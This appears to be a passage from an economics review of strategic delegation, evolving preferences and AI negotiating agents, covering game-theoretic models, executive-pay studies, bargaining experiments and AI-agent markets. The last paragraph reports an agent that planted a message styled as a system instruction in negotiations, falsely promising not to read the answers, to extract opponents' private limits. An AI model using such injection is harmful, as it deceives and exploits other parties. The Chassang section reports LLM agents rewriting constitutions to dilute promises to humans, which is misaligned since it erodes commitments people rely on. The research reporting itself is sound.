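But cooperation doesn't last either. Suppose everyone cooperates except with players they see to be selfish. A selfish newcomer gets 5 when its preferences are hidden and 1 when they are seen. If the chance of being seen is p, the newcomer averages 5 − 4p. Cooperators get 3, so the newcomer does worse than they do only if p is above one half. At 10 per cent, newcomers can upset both universal defection and universal cooperation.

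Heifetz and colleagues prove what sounds like a different result, that selection almost never eliminates distorted preferences in games where players can see each other's preferences and choose from a continuous range, such as prices. But they consider one family of distortions at a time, for example from spite to altruism, while Dekel and colleagues allow any preference. The Heifetz theorem therefore rules out a population of pure payoff maximisers, but it doesn't imply that the distortions that replace them are kind or efficient.

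In one example, players see each other's preferences with some error, and each player overestimates or underestimates the return on its own actions. With the price game's numbers, the population converges on overvaluing each extra unit of price by about 7.6, the same distortion that owners would create by charging their managers 7.6 for each unit sold. The errors in what players see have a maximum size, so a signal far enough from the norm cannot be due to error alone.

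### Evolving to deceive

All the results on visible preferences ignore the possibility that people will evolve to hide or fake them. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let each person inherit both a preference and a level of cognitive skill, where skill itself reduces fitness. When a more skilled person meets a less skilled one, there is some chance that the more skilled person will see the other's preferences and be able to make the other believe anything about what the more skilled person will do. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

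Heller and Mohlin prove that in almost all games, only efficient outcomes, meaning those with the highest total payoff, can be stable. This holds even when deception is easy and takes few resources, so deception does not leave the population stuck with defection. The most skilled people cannot deceive one another, so if they were playing inefficiently, newcomers of equal skill could use a secret handshake to recognise one another, cooperate among themselves and outperform them.

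Deception can still prevent an efficient outcome from lasting if the skill to deceive lowers a player's payoff only slightly. Suppose that in game B, the skill lowers the payoff by 1 and works 40 per cent of the time. A deceiver in a cooperative population gains an extra 2 by defecting whenever the deception works, or 0.8 on average, which is less than the 1 lost. If deception works 60 per cent of the time, the average gain is 1.2 and deceivers spread.

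More generally, let kₙ be the cost of skill level n and qₙ its chance of deceiving somebody with the lowest level. Heller and Mohlin show that if players have a way to punish each other, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from cheating on it is smaller than the lowest available value of

kₙ/qₙ.

In the example, this ratio is 2.5 when deception works 40 per cent of the time and about 1.7 when it works 60 per cent of the time. Mutual cooperation is not stable in the second case. Mutual defection cannot be stable either, because it is inefficient.

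The theorem depends on a generous assumption, that two people see each other's preferences perfectly whenever deception is impossible or fails. Heller and Mohlin emphasise the assumption's importance. It keeps the secret handshake available to people of equal skill, who in reality may fail to understand each other.

### Meeting one's own kind

Prosocial behaviour can also survive when preferences are completely hidden, if people tend to meet others like themselves. This can happen when children learn their values from their parents and neighbours, then deal mostly with people nearby.

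Let σ be the chance that a rare newcomer meets someone of its own kind because of this tendency. In game B, a newcomer who defects in a population of cooperators gets 1 from another defector and 5 from a cooperator. It averages 5 − 4σ, so defectors can't spread if σ is above one half. The calculation is the same as for visible preferences, except that the chance of meeting a fellow defector replaces the chance of being seen.

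In 2013, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull worked out which preferences evolution favours in this setting. They call a person with such preferences *homo moralis*. If π(x, y) is the true payoff from doing x when the other person does y, *homo moralis* maximises

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The second term, weighted by κ, is what the person would get if the other did the same thing. Alger and Weibull found that preferences with κ equal to σ are stable, and that preferences leading to different behaviour are unstable. When people meet at random, σ is zero and the stable preferences are selfish, which agrees with Ok and Vega-Redondo's result.

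People may also choose their partners deliberately. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) gives examples showing that neither pure selfishness nor a desire to maximise the pair's total payoff then wins in every game. No fixed mixture of these two objectives does either. Selfish people can get stuck in an inefficient way of playing and lose out to people who maximise the total payoff only when paired with their own type.

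### Does evolution end in kindness?

Salahshour and Couzin (2025) make a strong claim for prosocial preferences in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*. In their model, each player places a weight δ on the other player's payoff and 1 − δ on their own. Players see each other's weights and play an equilibrium. Simulations of 10,000 players start with everyone selfish, and each new player has a one in a thousand chance of receiving a random δ from 0 to 1.

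In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation depends on *conditional cooperators*, who are moderately kind and so cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. As before, such people can exist in game A but not in game B.

With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperation evolves only when the reward R is above 4. At R = 4.5, people with weights between 0.1 and 0.2 are conditional cooperators. In game B, where R is 3, defectors dominate.

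Even where cooperation evolves, the population keeps cycling. Conditional cooperators sometimes fail to cooperate with each other, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium between them. Unconditional cooperators avoid this problem and become more common. Defectors then exploit them and multiply. Conditional cooperators eventually recover because they don't cooperate with defectors.

Kindness lasts better in some other games. In the *stag hunt*, both players do best if they cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than one who defects. Selfish players can get stuck in mutual defection, while in the simulations a population of cooperators takes over. In chicken, people evolve just enough altruism to yield no matter what the other player does, which is an altruism weight of one half with the payoffs used earlier. But if players always settle on an equilibrium in which one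 yields and the other insists, the population evolves to yield to selfish people and insist against altruists.

Salahshour and Couzin correctly conclude that altruistic rationality can lead to cooperation in every class of two-player, two-move games, but game B shows that it does not do so in every game within a class. The model assumes that people know each other's weights exactly, and it leaves out spite.

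DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton's *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* raises the more basic objection that a person doesn't have to respond to other people's preferences at all. Most models of indirect evolution assume that everyone best-responds, but some people might visibly commit to one action whatever the other person does.

In the price game, people who evolved to care about each other charge 63 and earn about 3,308. A newcomer who always charges 63 earns the same. If working out a best response takes even slightly more effort than charging a fixed price, the newcomer does better and spreads. Once everybody charges a fixed 63, a newcomer who always charges 57.75 earns about 3,335. Prices keep falling until everyone charges 56, the equilibrium price for selfish sellers. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton prove that for a broad class of two-player games,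 this kind of fixed action is the only stable strategy when effort lowers a player's payoff.

The result changes when people play several different games. A fixed action suited to one game may be wrong for the next, and learning a separate action for each takes effort, whereas a single preference can guide behaviour in all of them. In simulations with two games, one in which players' actions helped each other and one in which they harmed each other, players evolved to care about others' payoffs if each extra rule took enough effort to learn. Fixed actions prevailed when the games were very similar or one of them was extremely rare.

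The evolved preference could be altruistic or spiteful. When one game had weak positive effects and the other had strong negative effects, the population became spiteful even if the second made up only a small share of games. Costs high enough to preserve such preferences led to nearly the highest total payoffs when most games rewarded kindness, and nearly the lowest when most rewarded spite. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton acknowledge that the costs needed in their simulations may look unrealistically large.

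Complexity costs also block the secret handshake, which requires people to tell their own kind from others. If everyone in the quantity game always produces 20, newcomers who produce 15 with each other earn 50 more whenever they meet one of their own. If they make up 1 per cent of the population, this raises their average payoff by only 0.5. If the cost of recognising one another is higher than 0.5, they die out and the population keeps its inefficient behaviour.

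### When kindness to outsiders slows growth

In all these models, the players who receive kindness may respond in ways that benefit the giver. Someone outside the game cannot respond this way. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, considers AI agents that run an economy on their own and can either share what they make with humans or use it to expand.

In Chassang's farming game, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops. The game pairs each barley farmer with a hops farmer at random, and if both agree to trade, they can make beer. Each then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms become vacant every round, and the more an agent invests, the more likely it is to win them. Each newly won farm inherits the winner's *constitution*, a short list of written principles. Farmers can read each other's constitutions before deciding whether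 to trade.

An agent that sends half its beer to humans has only half as much to invest as a selfish agent, so plain altruism dies out. Altruists could protect themselves by refusing to trade with agents that don't share. But an agent that shares and is also willing to trade with non-sharers loses nothing, because no agent checks whom its partners trade with. If these undemanding agents become common enough, selfish agents can trade with them and expand.

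The altruists could add a rule against trading with anyone who trades with selfish agents. But nobody would enforce this new rule, so agents could safely drop it. Chassang proves that this unravelling can start in any population with only finitely many levels of such rules, because agents can always drop the last rule without punishment. A population of purely selfish agents, by contrast, is stable.

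A rule that refers to itself avoids the problem. *Recursive enforcers* share with humans and refuse to trade with anyone who lacks any part of their constitution, including this rule, so a farm that weakens any part of the constitution loses its trade with them. If enforcers send half their beer to humans, they can resist selfish invaders that make up less than a third of the population. This is because each enforcer invests only half its beer but can trade with more than two thirds of the farms it meets, while an invader invests all its beer but can trade with less than a third.

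That protects enforcers against a few invaders, but in a small population with repeated mutations, a run of bad luck will eventually take the invaders past one third. Enforcers find it far harder to return, because they need to reach more than two thirds. In a population of ten farms, a single selfish mutant takes over with a probability of about 1 in 38, while a single enforcer takes over a selfish population with a probability of 1 in 19,683. If mutations in each direction are equally common and very rare, the population spends 512 times as long in the selfish state. With N farms and a share s going to humans, the ratio of time in the enforcing state to time in the selfish state is

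(1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹,

which shrinks quickly as the population grows.

Chassang's remedy is a *pragmatic enforcer*, which shares, and excludes others, only when it has enough allies. Suppose 60 per cent of the population are enforcers and the rest are selfish. An ordinary enforcer trades 60 per cent of the time and invests half its beer, so its investment averages 0.3, against 0.4 for a selfish agent. A pragmatic enforcer would temporarily stop sharing and invest 0.6, which lets its numbers recover. In a minority, it would also trade with everyone, and so do as well as a selfish agent. Chassang proves that with suitable thresholds and very rare mutations, everyone is a pragmatic enforcer at least half the time.

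Humans receive nothing from pragmatic enforcers while sharing is suspended. The theorem also assumes that selfish agents turn into enforcers as often as enforcers turn selfish, which Chassang considers optimistic because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

Chassang also simulated the economy with 100 farms run by OpenAI's language model gpt-6-luna. In every round, 40 farms died, and each farm had a 25 per cent chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch. The model then revised every constitution in light of the farm's recent results. Each starting constitution went through ten runs of 100 rounds, with these average totals:

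| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Refuses agents that don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Recursive enforcers sent humans a larger share of the beer than agents with the simpler rule did, but hardly any more beer in total, because they refused so many trades. Pragmatic enforcers sent about a quarter more beer than either group. They refused as many trades as recursive enforcers did, but relaxed their rules when doing so helped them survive.

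The pragmatic constitution was milder than the one in the theorem. It required an agent to send 30 per cent to humans even when its trading partner did not share, and to relax its trading rules if the average share in the last round was below 40 per cent. Humans also received the most beer under pragmatic enforcement in runs with two other models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-5-mini. Recursive enforcement did well less consistently, and in one version with gpt-5-mini it gave humans less than the simpler rule did.

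None of the constitutions stopped the decline. In the last 20 rounds, agents that had started with any of the first three constitutions sent only about 6 per cent of their beer to humans. Pragmatic enforcers sent more throughout, but their share also fell. As agents revised their constitutions, they diluted their promises to humans, merged them with goals about growth or replaced them with useful facts about seeds. They seldom became purely selfish all at once. Chassang set the death and mutation rates high to save computing costs, so the speed of this decline is not a forecast.

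Visible constitutions may also be hard to achieve. A company can publish the principles it gives an AI, but outsiders may struggle to check that those principles guide every decision. Refusing to trade works only while agents need each other, so a few integrated producers could ignore the threat.

### A commitment that erodes its own support

In Ao and Wu (2026), *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, people choose which AI will act for them in a prisoner's dilemma, and evolution changes the people, not the AIs. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation beyond its true payoff. Everyone can see which AI another person has chosen, but not which type that person is. An *unconstrained AI* leaves its user free to cooperate or defect, and a *moral AI* can only cooperate.

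Ao and Wu illustrate the model with the payoffs of game B and give conditional cooperators an extra satisfaction of 3 from mutual cooperation. Without AI, conditional cooperators risk cooperating only if they make up at least half the population, but with AI, cooperation begins once they make up more than a sixth. Some conditional cooperators choose the moral AI, and others, seeing that it will cooperate, cooperate in return.

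Selfish people see the same commitment and exploit it. The table applies Ao and Wu's formulas to these numbers and leaves out the extra satisfaction, which doesn't affect evolutionary success.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Proportion of them using moral AI | Their average true payoff | Selfish people's average true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
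| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without AI, everyone in these populations would defect and get 1. When 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, the moral AI benefits both groups, but selfish people much more. Selfish people therefore become more common, and demand for the moral AI falls. The share of conditional cooperators stops falling at a sixth of the population. By then, nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects. If it had never existed, conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 per cent, though they would still have defected.

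Making the commitment harder to see slows the decline in conditional cooperators. If each person has a 50 per cent chance of seeing the other's AI, the moral AI is less attractive, and people abandon it when conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population. A small flaw in the commitment has the opposite effect. If the moral AI leaves its user free to defect 20 per cent of the time, others still cooperate with it, and the user can sometimes exploit them. People therefore keep using the moral AI for longer, and conditional cooperators fall to a seventh of the population.

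The moral AI is vulnerable because it has to cooperate with everyone it meets, so Ao and Wu also let people refuse to interact after seeing the other person's AI. If either refuses, both get a payoff between 0 and 3. In one equilibrium of this version, everybody uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it too, since otherwise they would have no one to exploit. Everyone gets 3, and conditional cooperators' share of the population stops falling.

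This resembles Chassang's use of refused trades, but here refusal makes selfish people behave well without making them less common. It is also only one of several equilibria. If refusing gives both people 0.5, for instance, users of the moral AI may still deal with unconstrained opponents because enough of them are conditional cooperators to make the risk worthwhile. Selfish people can then exploit those users as before. With that payoff, equilibria that favour selfish people exist even when conditional cooperators are only a twelfth of the population, half the share at which their decline would have stopped without the right to refuse. Ao and Wu prove that selfish people do at least as well as conditional cooperators in every equilibrium, so refusal can halt the decline of conditional cooperators but cannot reverse it.

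## Do people and firms really choose distorted representatives?

In most of these models, a principal picks a delegate because of how others will react. Real principals also delegate for other reasons, and each reason calls for a different kind of delegate. For example, a company hires a manager who knows the industry, a house seller uses an agent to save time, and a minister leaves an unpopular cut to an independent body.

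| Reason for delegating | Delegate the principal wants | What others need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Someone with usefully different aims | The delegate's aims, before they act |
| Expertise or saving effort | Someone with the same aims | Nothing |
| Avoiding blame | Someone who will do the unpleasant thing | That the delegate made the decision |

Political scientists call the preference for experts who agree with you the *ally principle*. Evidence of strategic delegation has to show that a principal chose a delegate who disagrees with them, and did so because the other side could see the choice.

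### What firms did when they had to publish pay plans

In 2006, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring listed companies to publish the measures and targets behind their top executives' pay. Companies already had to report how much they paid these executives, but few had revealed in any detail what the pay depended on. Katz argued that an aggressive contract should influence rivals only if they can see it, so the new rule should have made such contracts more useful. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, tested whether firms responded by tying chief executives' pay to revenue.

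In theory, mainly large firms that compete on quantity should choose representatives tougher than their owners, because toughness backfires in price competition and rivals barely notice a small firm's output.

Bloomfield used data on 866 firms from 2002 to 2009. Up to 2005, about 15 per cent of both larger and smaller quantity competitors gave their chief executives revenue-based pay. In 2006 the figure rose to 21 per cent among the larger firms and was 14 per cent among the smaller ones.

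The timing also fits. Companies whose financial year ended in December had to comply for 2006, and the others a year later. Among large firms that compete on quantity, revenue-based pay became about 10 percentage points more common in 2006 at the December companies. At the others, it stayed level that year and rose by about 12 points in 2007. Large firms that compete on price showed no such pattern.

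Companies could have published their pay plans voluntarily before 2006, but the announcements probably would not have been believable. Earlier research had found that boards often departed from the plans they announced. After 2006, a board that did this had to explain why publicly.

The main rival explanation is that revenue-based pay solves an ordinary problem between owners and managers. If costs move unpredictably, for example, basing pay on revenue spares managers a risk they can't control. Liu, Srivastava and Yin (2023), in *Alignment between Compensation-Contracting and Value-Relevance Roles of Revenues*, found that firms use revenue in pay contracts when it carries information about a company's value that earnings do not. Such reasons probably explain much of the revenue-based pay that existed before the rule. But they could explain the change only if they shifted in 2006 for some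 firms and 2007 for others, and mainly for large firms that compete on quantity.

If the relationship between owners and managers had changed, firms would probably also have changed how often they rewarded earnings or cash flow, or how much of an executive's pay was at risk. Bloomfield found no matching change in any of these. His results also held when he dropped each of 48 industries in turn, and when he allowed every industry to have its own trend and its own response to the rule.

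The weakest part of the study is the sorting of industries, since nobody can directly observe whether firms' actions are substitutes or complements. Bloomfield used three measures:

- whether a rival's growth in sales appeared to lower or raise the profit a firm made from its own growth;
- how much of an industry's assets were in plant and equipment, which make output slow to adjust;
- how little firms spent on research and advertising, which suggests similar products.

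The three measures often classify industries differently. Steel is a price industry on the first and a quantity industry on the other two, while banking is a price industry only on the second. All three give the same overall result, which is reassuring because the second and third are almost uncorrelated.

The theory also implies that price competitors should move away from rewarding revenue. Larger price competitors became slightly less likely to reward revenue on two of the three measures, but the evidence is weak. The data record only whether a chief executive had a revenue target, so they can't show whether firms gave revenue the weight the theory implies.

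Chief executives seem to act on these targets. They were about ten times as likely to just reach a revenue goal as to just miss it. When a firm adopted revenue-based pay, its production costs rose by about 5 per cent relative to its assets, whether or not it had to disclose the contract. Rivals' behaviour, however, was related only to contracts they could see. Among firms that compete on quantity, a typical increase in rivals' disclosed revenue-based pay went with a 2.6 per cent fall in a firm's own production costs. Firms choose their contracts, so these correlations with production costs may have other causes.

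The published version of the study, *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021), also reports that the change in pay coincided with higher spending on production and lower profit margins, which is what the owners' prisoner's dilemma would produce. The disclosure rule was meant to inform investors, but it may have pushed some firms to compete harder, to the benefit of their customers.

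A pay contract can make managers hostile to rivals even if the firm's owners had another purpose. Many companies pay chief executives according to how their shares perform against those of rivals, and economists usually explain this as a way to keep industry-wide luck from affecting pay. Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans, in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer‐Harming Disclosures*, found that such companies routinely release information that lowers rivals' share prices, sometimes naming the rival. The releases seem to target the companies whose share price falls would most increase the chief executive's pay.

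Firms also shape their managers' aims through organisational structure, not just pay. In Vroom (2006), *Organizational Design and the Intensity of Rivalry*, a firm can split production from marketing and let the two negotiate an internal price. If that price is above the true cost of production, the marketing manager sells less, so the split can offset an aggressive pay contract. In some equilibria, two identical firms choose opposite designs. One splits its departments and rewards its marketing manager for hurting the rival, while the other stays centralised and rewards its manager for the rival's success. Vroom illustrates this with the market for turbine generators, where General Electric was decentralised and focused on beating competitors, while Westinghouse kept tight central control. The example doesn't show that either firm chose its structure for this reason, but it suggests that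 someone who studies only pay could misjudge how aggressive a firm is.

### Owners who declined the aggressive contract

In laboratory experiments, researchers can set the kind of competition instead of having to infer it. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, had 72 students in Berlin play owners and managers. The market was equivalent to the quantity game described earlier. Each owner chose between a contract that rewarded only profit and one that added a sales bonus of 12 per unit. Everyone saw both contracts, and the managers then chose how much to produce.

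Each session lasted 15 "years". In theory, every owner should have chosen the sales bonus in all three versions of the experiment.

| Version | Share of choices that were the sales bonus |
|---|---|
| Same rival throughout, four output decisions a year | 18% |
| New rival each year, four output decisions a year | 16% |
| New rival each year, one output decision a year | 27% |

In the version with a new rival and four decisions a year, seven of the 12 owners chose the bonus in the third year but none did in the last five years, so they didn't simply overlook it. An ordinary wish to cooperate doesn't explain this well either, because cooperation in prisoner's dilemma experiments usually declines with practice.

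Owners' profits explain it better. The table shows what an owner earned when the same two firms were paired throughout. The two approximate figures are calculated from average output.

| Own manager's contract | Rival manager's contract | Predicted profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Profit only | 400 | About 420 |
| Sales bonus | Profit only | 448 | 293 |
| Profit only | Sales bonus | 256 | 272 |
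| Sales bonus | Sales bonus | 288 | About 265 |

The bonus was predicted to raise an owner's profit by making the rival's manager cut output from 20 to 16. But managers without a bonus produced 23 on average when their rival had one, up from about 19 when neither manager had one. Managers with a bonus produced about 24, less than the predicted 28.

At those outputs, a manager facing a rival with a bonus would have earned the most by producing about 18. Producing 23 reduced the profit of the manager's own firm by about 8 per cent and the rival's by almost 30 per cent. Huck and colleagues suggest that people dislike falling behind and will give up profit to avoid it.

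The managers therefore had preferences of their own, which turned strategic substitutes into something closer to complements. Under the slope rule, a tough contract is then a mistake, so the owners were right to decline it. In the version with one decision a year, the average outputs imply a much smaller loss from choosing the bonus, which may explain why more owners chose it there.

The experiment offered only one size of bonus, and a milder one might have provoked less retaliation. Huck and colleagues also suspect that the theory would predict behavior better if the firms had different costs, since some inequality would then be unavoidable and managers might resent it less.

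### Delegates in bargaining experiments

In *Strategic delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), people played the ultimatum game, and in some treatments a delegate acted for the proposer or the responder. The proposer's offer is already final when the responder sees it, so using a delegate to make it adds no further commitment. In theory, the responder should therefore treat the same offer the same way whoever makes it.

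Yet proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether using one was optional or required. Responders may have been less willing to punish a low offer because a rejection would also have hurt the delegate. The proposers openly paid their delegates to make unfair offers, so responders could see that the low offers were the proposers' idea.

Responders, however, got a smaller share when the proposer couldn't see their delegate's instructions, because proposers expected the delegate to accept a low offer. Koçkesen and Ok's model predicts the opposite for a responder who chooses to pay for a delegate, since the proposer should infer that the delegate is tough. The proposers in the experiment seem to have reasoned more simply, perhaps thinking that someone acting for another person would be less insulted by a low offer.

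The proposers' gain looks more like avoiding blame than like commitment. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) found that people punish someone less for an unfair decision if a delegate made it, even when they understand that the person delegated to escape punishment. Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving credit*, found that people also reward someone less for a fair decision if a delegate made it.

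People therefore have a reason to send a delegate when they plan to be harsh and to act in person when they plan to be generous. This would make delegates look tougher than their principals even if nobody had thought about commitment. An experiment can separate the two motives by varying whether the other side knows the delegate's aims before it moves, because that knowledge matters for commitment but not for blame.

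Schotter et al. (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, noted that people who bargain face to face in the laboratory nearly always reach efficient deals, while bargaining in the real world often breaks down. They proposed that the difference arises because real negotiations usually take place between agents. In their experiment, bargaining through agents was substantially less efficient than bargaining between principals.

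This agrees with the models in which tough delegates cause breakdowns. But waste alone doesn't show that the principals made their agents tough on purpose. An agent might also lose a deal by misjudging what the principal would accept, or by caring less than the principal about losing it.

### Voters and their negotiators

Like Schelling's board of directors, voters may get a better deal by sending a reluctant bargainer, here someone less keen on a shared project than they are. But some political economists have argued that voters should choose an enthusiast, who is more likely to be part of the winning coalition. *Strategic delegation and voting rules* (Harstad, 2010) shows that the better choice depends on how many votes a decision needs.

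An earlier version, Harstad (2008), sets out the model in detail. Many districts decide on a project, and a coalition just large enough to pass it settles who pays. The coalition's members divide the gain so that each delegate is equally satisfied. A delegate who values the project at €8 million instead of €10 million therefore gets the district a deal worth €2 million more.

However, the coalition consists of the delegates who value the project most, because they need the least compensation. Districts outside it pay the maximum tax and get no compensation. If a decision needs only a bare majority, there are many outsiders to tax and few insiders to share the money. Being an insider is then important, so voters choose delegates who favor the project strongly. If the decision needs nearly everyone's support, most districts will be insiders anyway, and voters prefer a delegate who bargains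 hard.

The table applies Harstad's formula to one example. The average district is indifferent to the project, districts' valuations span a range of 4, and outsiders pay at most 2. The project's cost may turn out up to 6 higher or lower than expected, and whoever forms the coalition keeps half of the coalition's gain.

| Votes needed | How much more the delegate values the project than the voters do |
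|---|---|
| 50% | +1.0 |
| 59% | −0.8 |
| 67% | −2.0 |
| 75% | −3.2 |

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1896 for requiring unanimity, because a majority would approve projects whose costs fall on the minority. Harstad finds that Wicksell would be right if districts voted for themselves. With delegates, unanimity leads every district to send someone who is reluctant to approve projects, and worthwhile projects fail. Requiring a smaller majority is better, because the coalition's disregard for outsiders offsets the delegates' reluctance. In the example, the two effects cancel out when the required majority is about 59 per cent.

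Other features of the system also affect the choice. If coalitions are already fixed when a project comes up, enthusiasm won't help a delegate join one, so voters lean towards choosing a reluctant one. If the delegate also governs at home, a distorted choice has a drawback, because a minister who is too hostile to trade in negotiations abroad will also be too hostile to it in domestic decisions.

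Harstad points out that the European Union seems to fit. Observers often describe the Council, which usually needs unanimity or a large majority, as more attached to the status quo than the Commission and the Parliament, which decide by simple majority. But these bodies differ in many other ways. For example, the Council's members are national ministers, who might guard national powers under any voting rule.

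Elections provide a more direct test, because the same citizens vote for both national and European representatives. Since 1990, voters in the countries that gain most from the European Union and in those that gain least have favoured extreme candidates for the European Parliament more than voters in the countries between them have. A model of strategic voting predicts this U-shape for countries bargaining over federal policy. Voters in a country that loses from the union may simply dislike it and sincerely choose hostile representatives, but that explanation is less convincing for the countries that gain most.

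Voters may also choose reluctant representatives for reasons unrelated to bargaining. Klumpp (2010) models a legislature in which a randomly chosen member makes a proposal and the others vote on it. In this model, voters may elect someone who wants less change than they do, to protect themselves against an extreme proposal from another district. This is most likely when districts want very different things. The election of a reluctant representative is therefore not, by itself, evidence that voters were seeking leverage.

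Conflict between countries gives voters a different incentive. In Brandauer and Englmaier (2006), *A Model of Strategic Delegation in Contests between Groups*, each country elects a politician who decides how much to spend on winning a disputed prize, and a country's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Suppose the typical voter values the prize at 100 in country A and 80 in country B, and the most hawkish politician available values it at 400. The voters choose these politicians:

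| | Country A | Country B | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize to the typical voter | 100 | 80 | |
| Spending if typical voters decide | 25 | 20 | 44 |
| Value of the prize to the elected politician | 400 | 44 | |
| Spending if politicians decide | 36 | 4 | 40 |

Country A chooses its most extreme hawk as leader and country B responds with a dove, so a small difference between voters becomes a large one between leaders. Country A's chance of winning rises from 56 to 90 per cent, and the two countries together waste slightly less. Brandauer and Englmaier note that the political scientist Ido Oren found a similar pattern in military spending by India and Pakistan, where high spending on one side went with low spending on the other. But spending figures can't show whether voters chose leaders for strategic reasons.

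Leaders who face re-election may not bargain the way their own views would suggest. Melnick and Smith (2022) find that a hawkish leader has a bargaining advantage over a dovish one only under certain assumptions about how voters judge their leaders. The terms a foreign government offers before an election can also influence who wins.

Iran's 2021 presidential election shows how hard it is to identify voters' motives in practice. The winner, Ebrahim Raisi, was more hawkish than his predecessor and insisted on more sanctions relief in exchange for reviving the nuclear agreement. Some of his voters may have wanted a tougher negotiator than themselves. Others may have shared his views, or concluded from the American withdrawal that compromise had failed. The authorities had also barred several of his most prominent rivals from standing.

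## What happens when people choose objectives for AI agents?

Unlike voters, who can keep their reasons to themselves, people who send an AI agent to bargain usually have to write down what it should do. Researchers can change those instructions, rerun the same negotiation and compare the results. The answer also matters to companies, since Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

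A principal can shape an agent's behaviour through a *prompt*, the written instructions the agent reads before it starts. The principal can also choose a different model, because two models may bargain differently under the same prompt. A developer can also train a model to pursue a particular objective. *Loyal Agents* (2026), for example, describes a training method that rewards an agent for withholding information its opponent could exploit.

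All of these can change an agent's skill as well as its aims. An agent that calculates better may get better prices even from an opponent who knows nothing about it. The theory of strategic delegation predicts, more narrowly, that a tougher objective benefits the person who chose it because the other side expects the agent to act on it and gives way.

### Aggressive instructions in a real market

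In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company let its Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style, and the answers shaped their agent's prompt. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without human intervention.

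Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The deals in one of the all-Opus markets were real. Agents there made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and their owners then met to exchange the goods.

Participants completed about two more deals with Opus, the stronger model, than with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Participants didn't seem to notice the difference, and rated deals by the two models as equally fair.

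Aggressive instructions had much less effect. Sellers who had asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference was about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers did not pay less.

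Controlling for asking prices, though, may remove part of the effect the theory describes. Schelling's board of directors gave its agent a price limit rather than instructions about how to speak, and in Nash's bargaining theory a delegate's reservation value affects the price but its tone does not. But the $6 doesn't show that high asking prices worked either, since the aggressive sellers may have owned better things.

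The experiment met two of the three conditions for a useful commitment. Owners could not overrule their agents during trading, and the other agents could adjust in response. But Anthropic does not report showing any agent another's instructions. An agent could only guess from the conversation whether its opponent had a firm limit or was bluffing, and a buyer who met a stubborn seller could often try another. Participants also chose their own instructions, so aggressive bargainers may have differed from the rest in other ways. With 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

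### Warm agents and ruthless ones

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT ran a much larger comparison of prompts in February 2025, as an online competition. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that then played a round-robin tournament. In more than 180,000 negotiations, the agents bargained over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. OpenAI provided access to the model, which must be several generations old by now.

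Agents with warm, empathetic prompts generally did better than cold or ruthless ones. Aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms when they reached a deal, but were also more likely to reach an impasse. This matches the models in which toughness raises the risk of breakdown. MIT Sloan gives the example of an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. It struggled to claim value because other agents routinely walked away from it.

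A more successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It pursued a hawkish objective in a kind manner. Its toughness may have helped because it was hidden, which would not be true of a commitment. An opponent that had read its prompt might have trusted it less.

Since participants wrote their own prompts, the people who chose warmth may also have been better at writing prompts. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness. It is also unclear how far the result applies to people who bargain with machines. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports that some studies find strong similarities between human and AI negotiations, while others find important differences.

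The competition also showed that an agent's private limits may not stay private. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents a message, styled as a system instruction, that asked them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one. The message said that "Inject+Voss" would not see the answers. This trick helped it claim a great deal of value.

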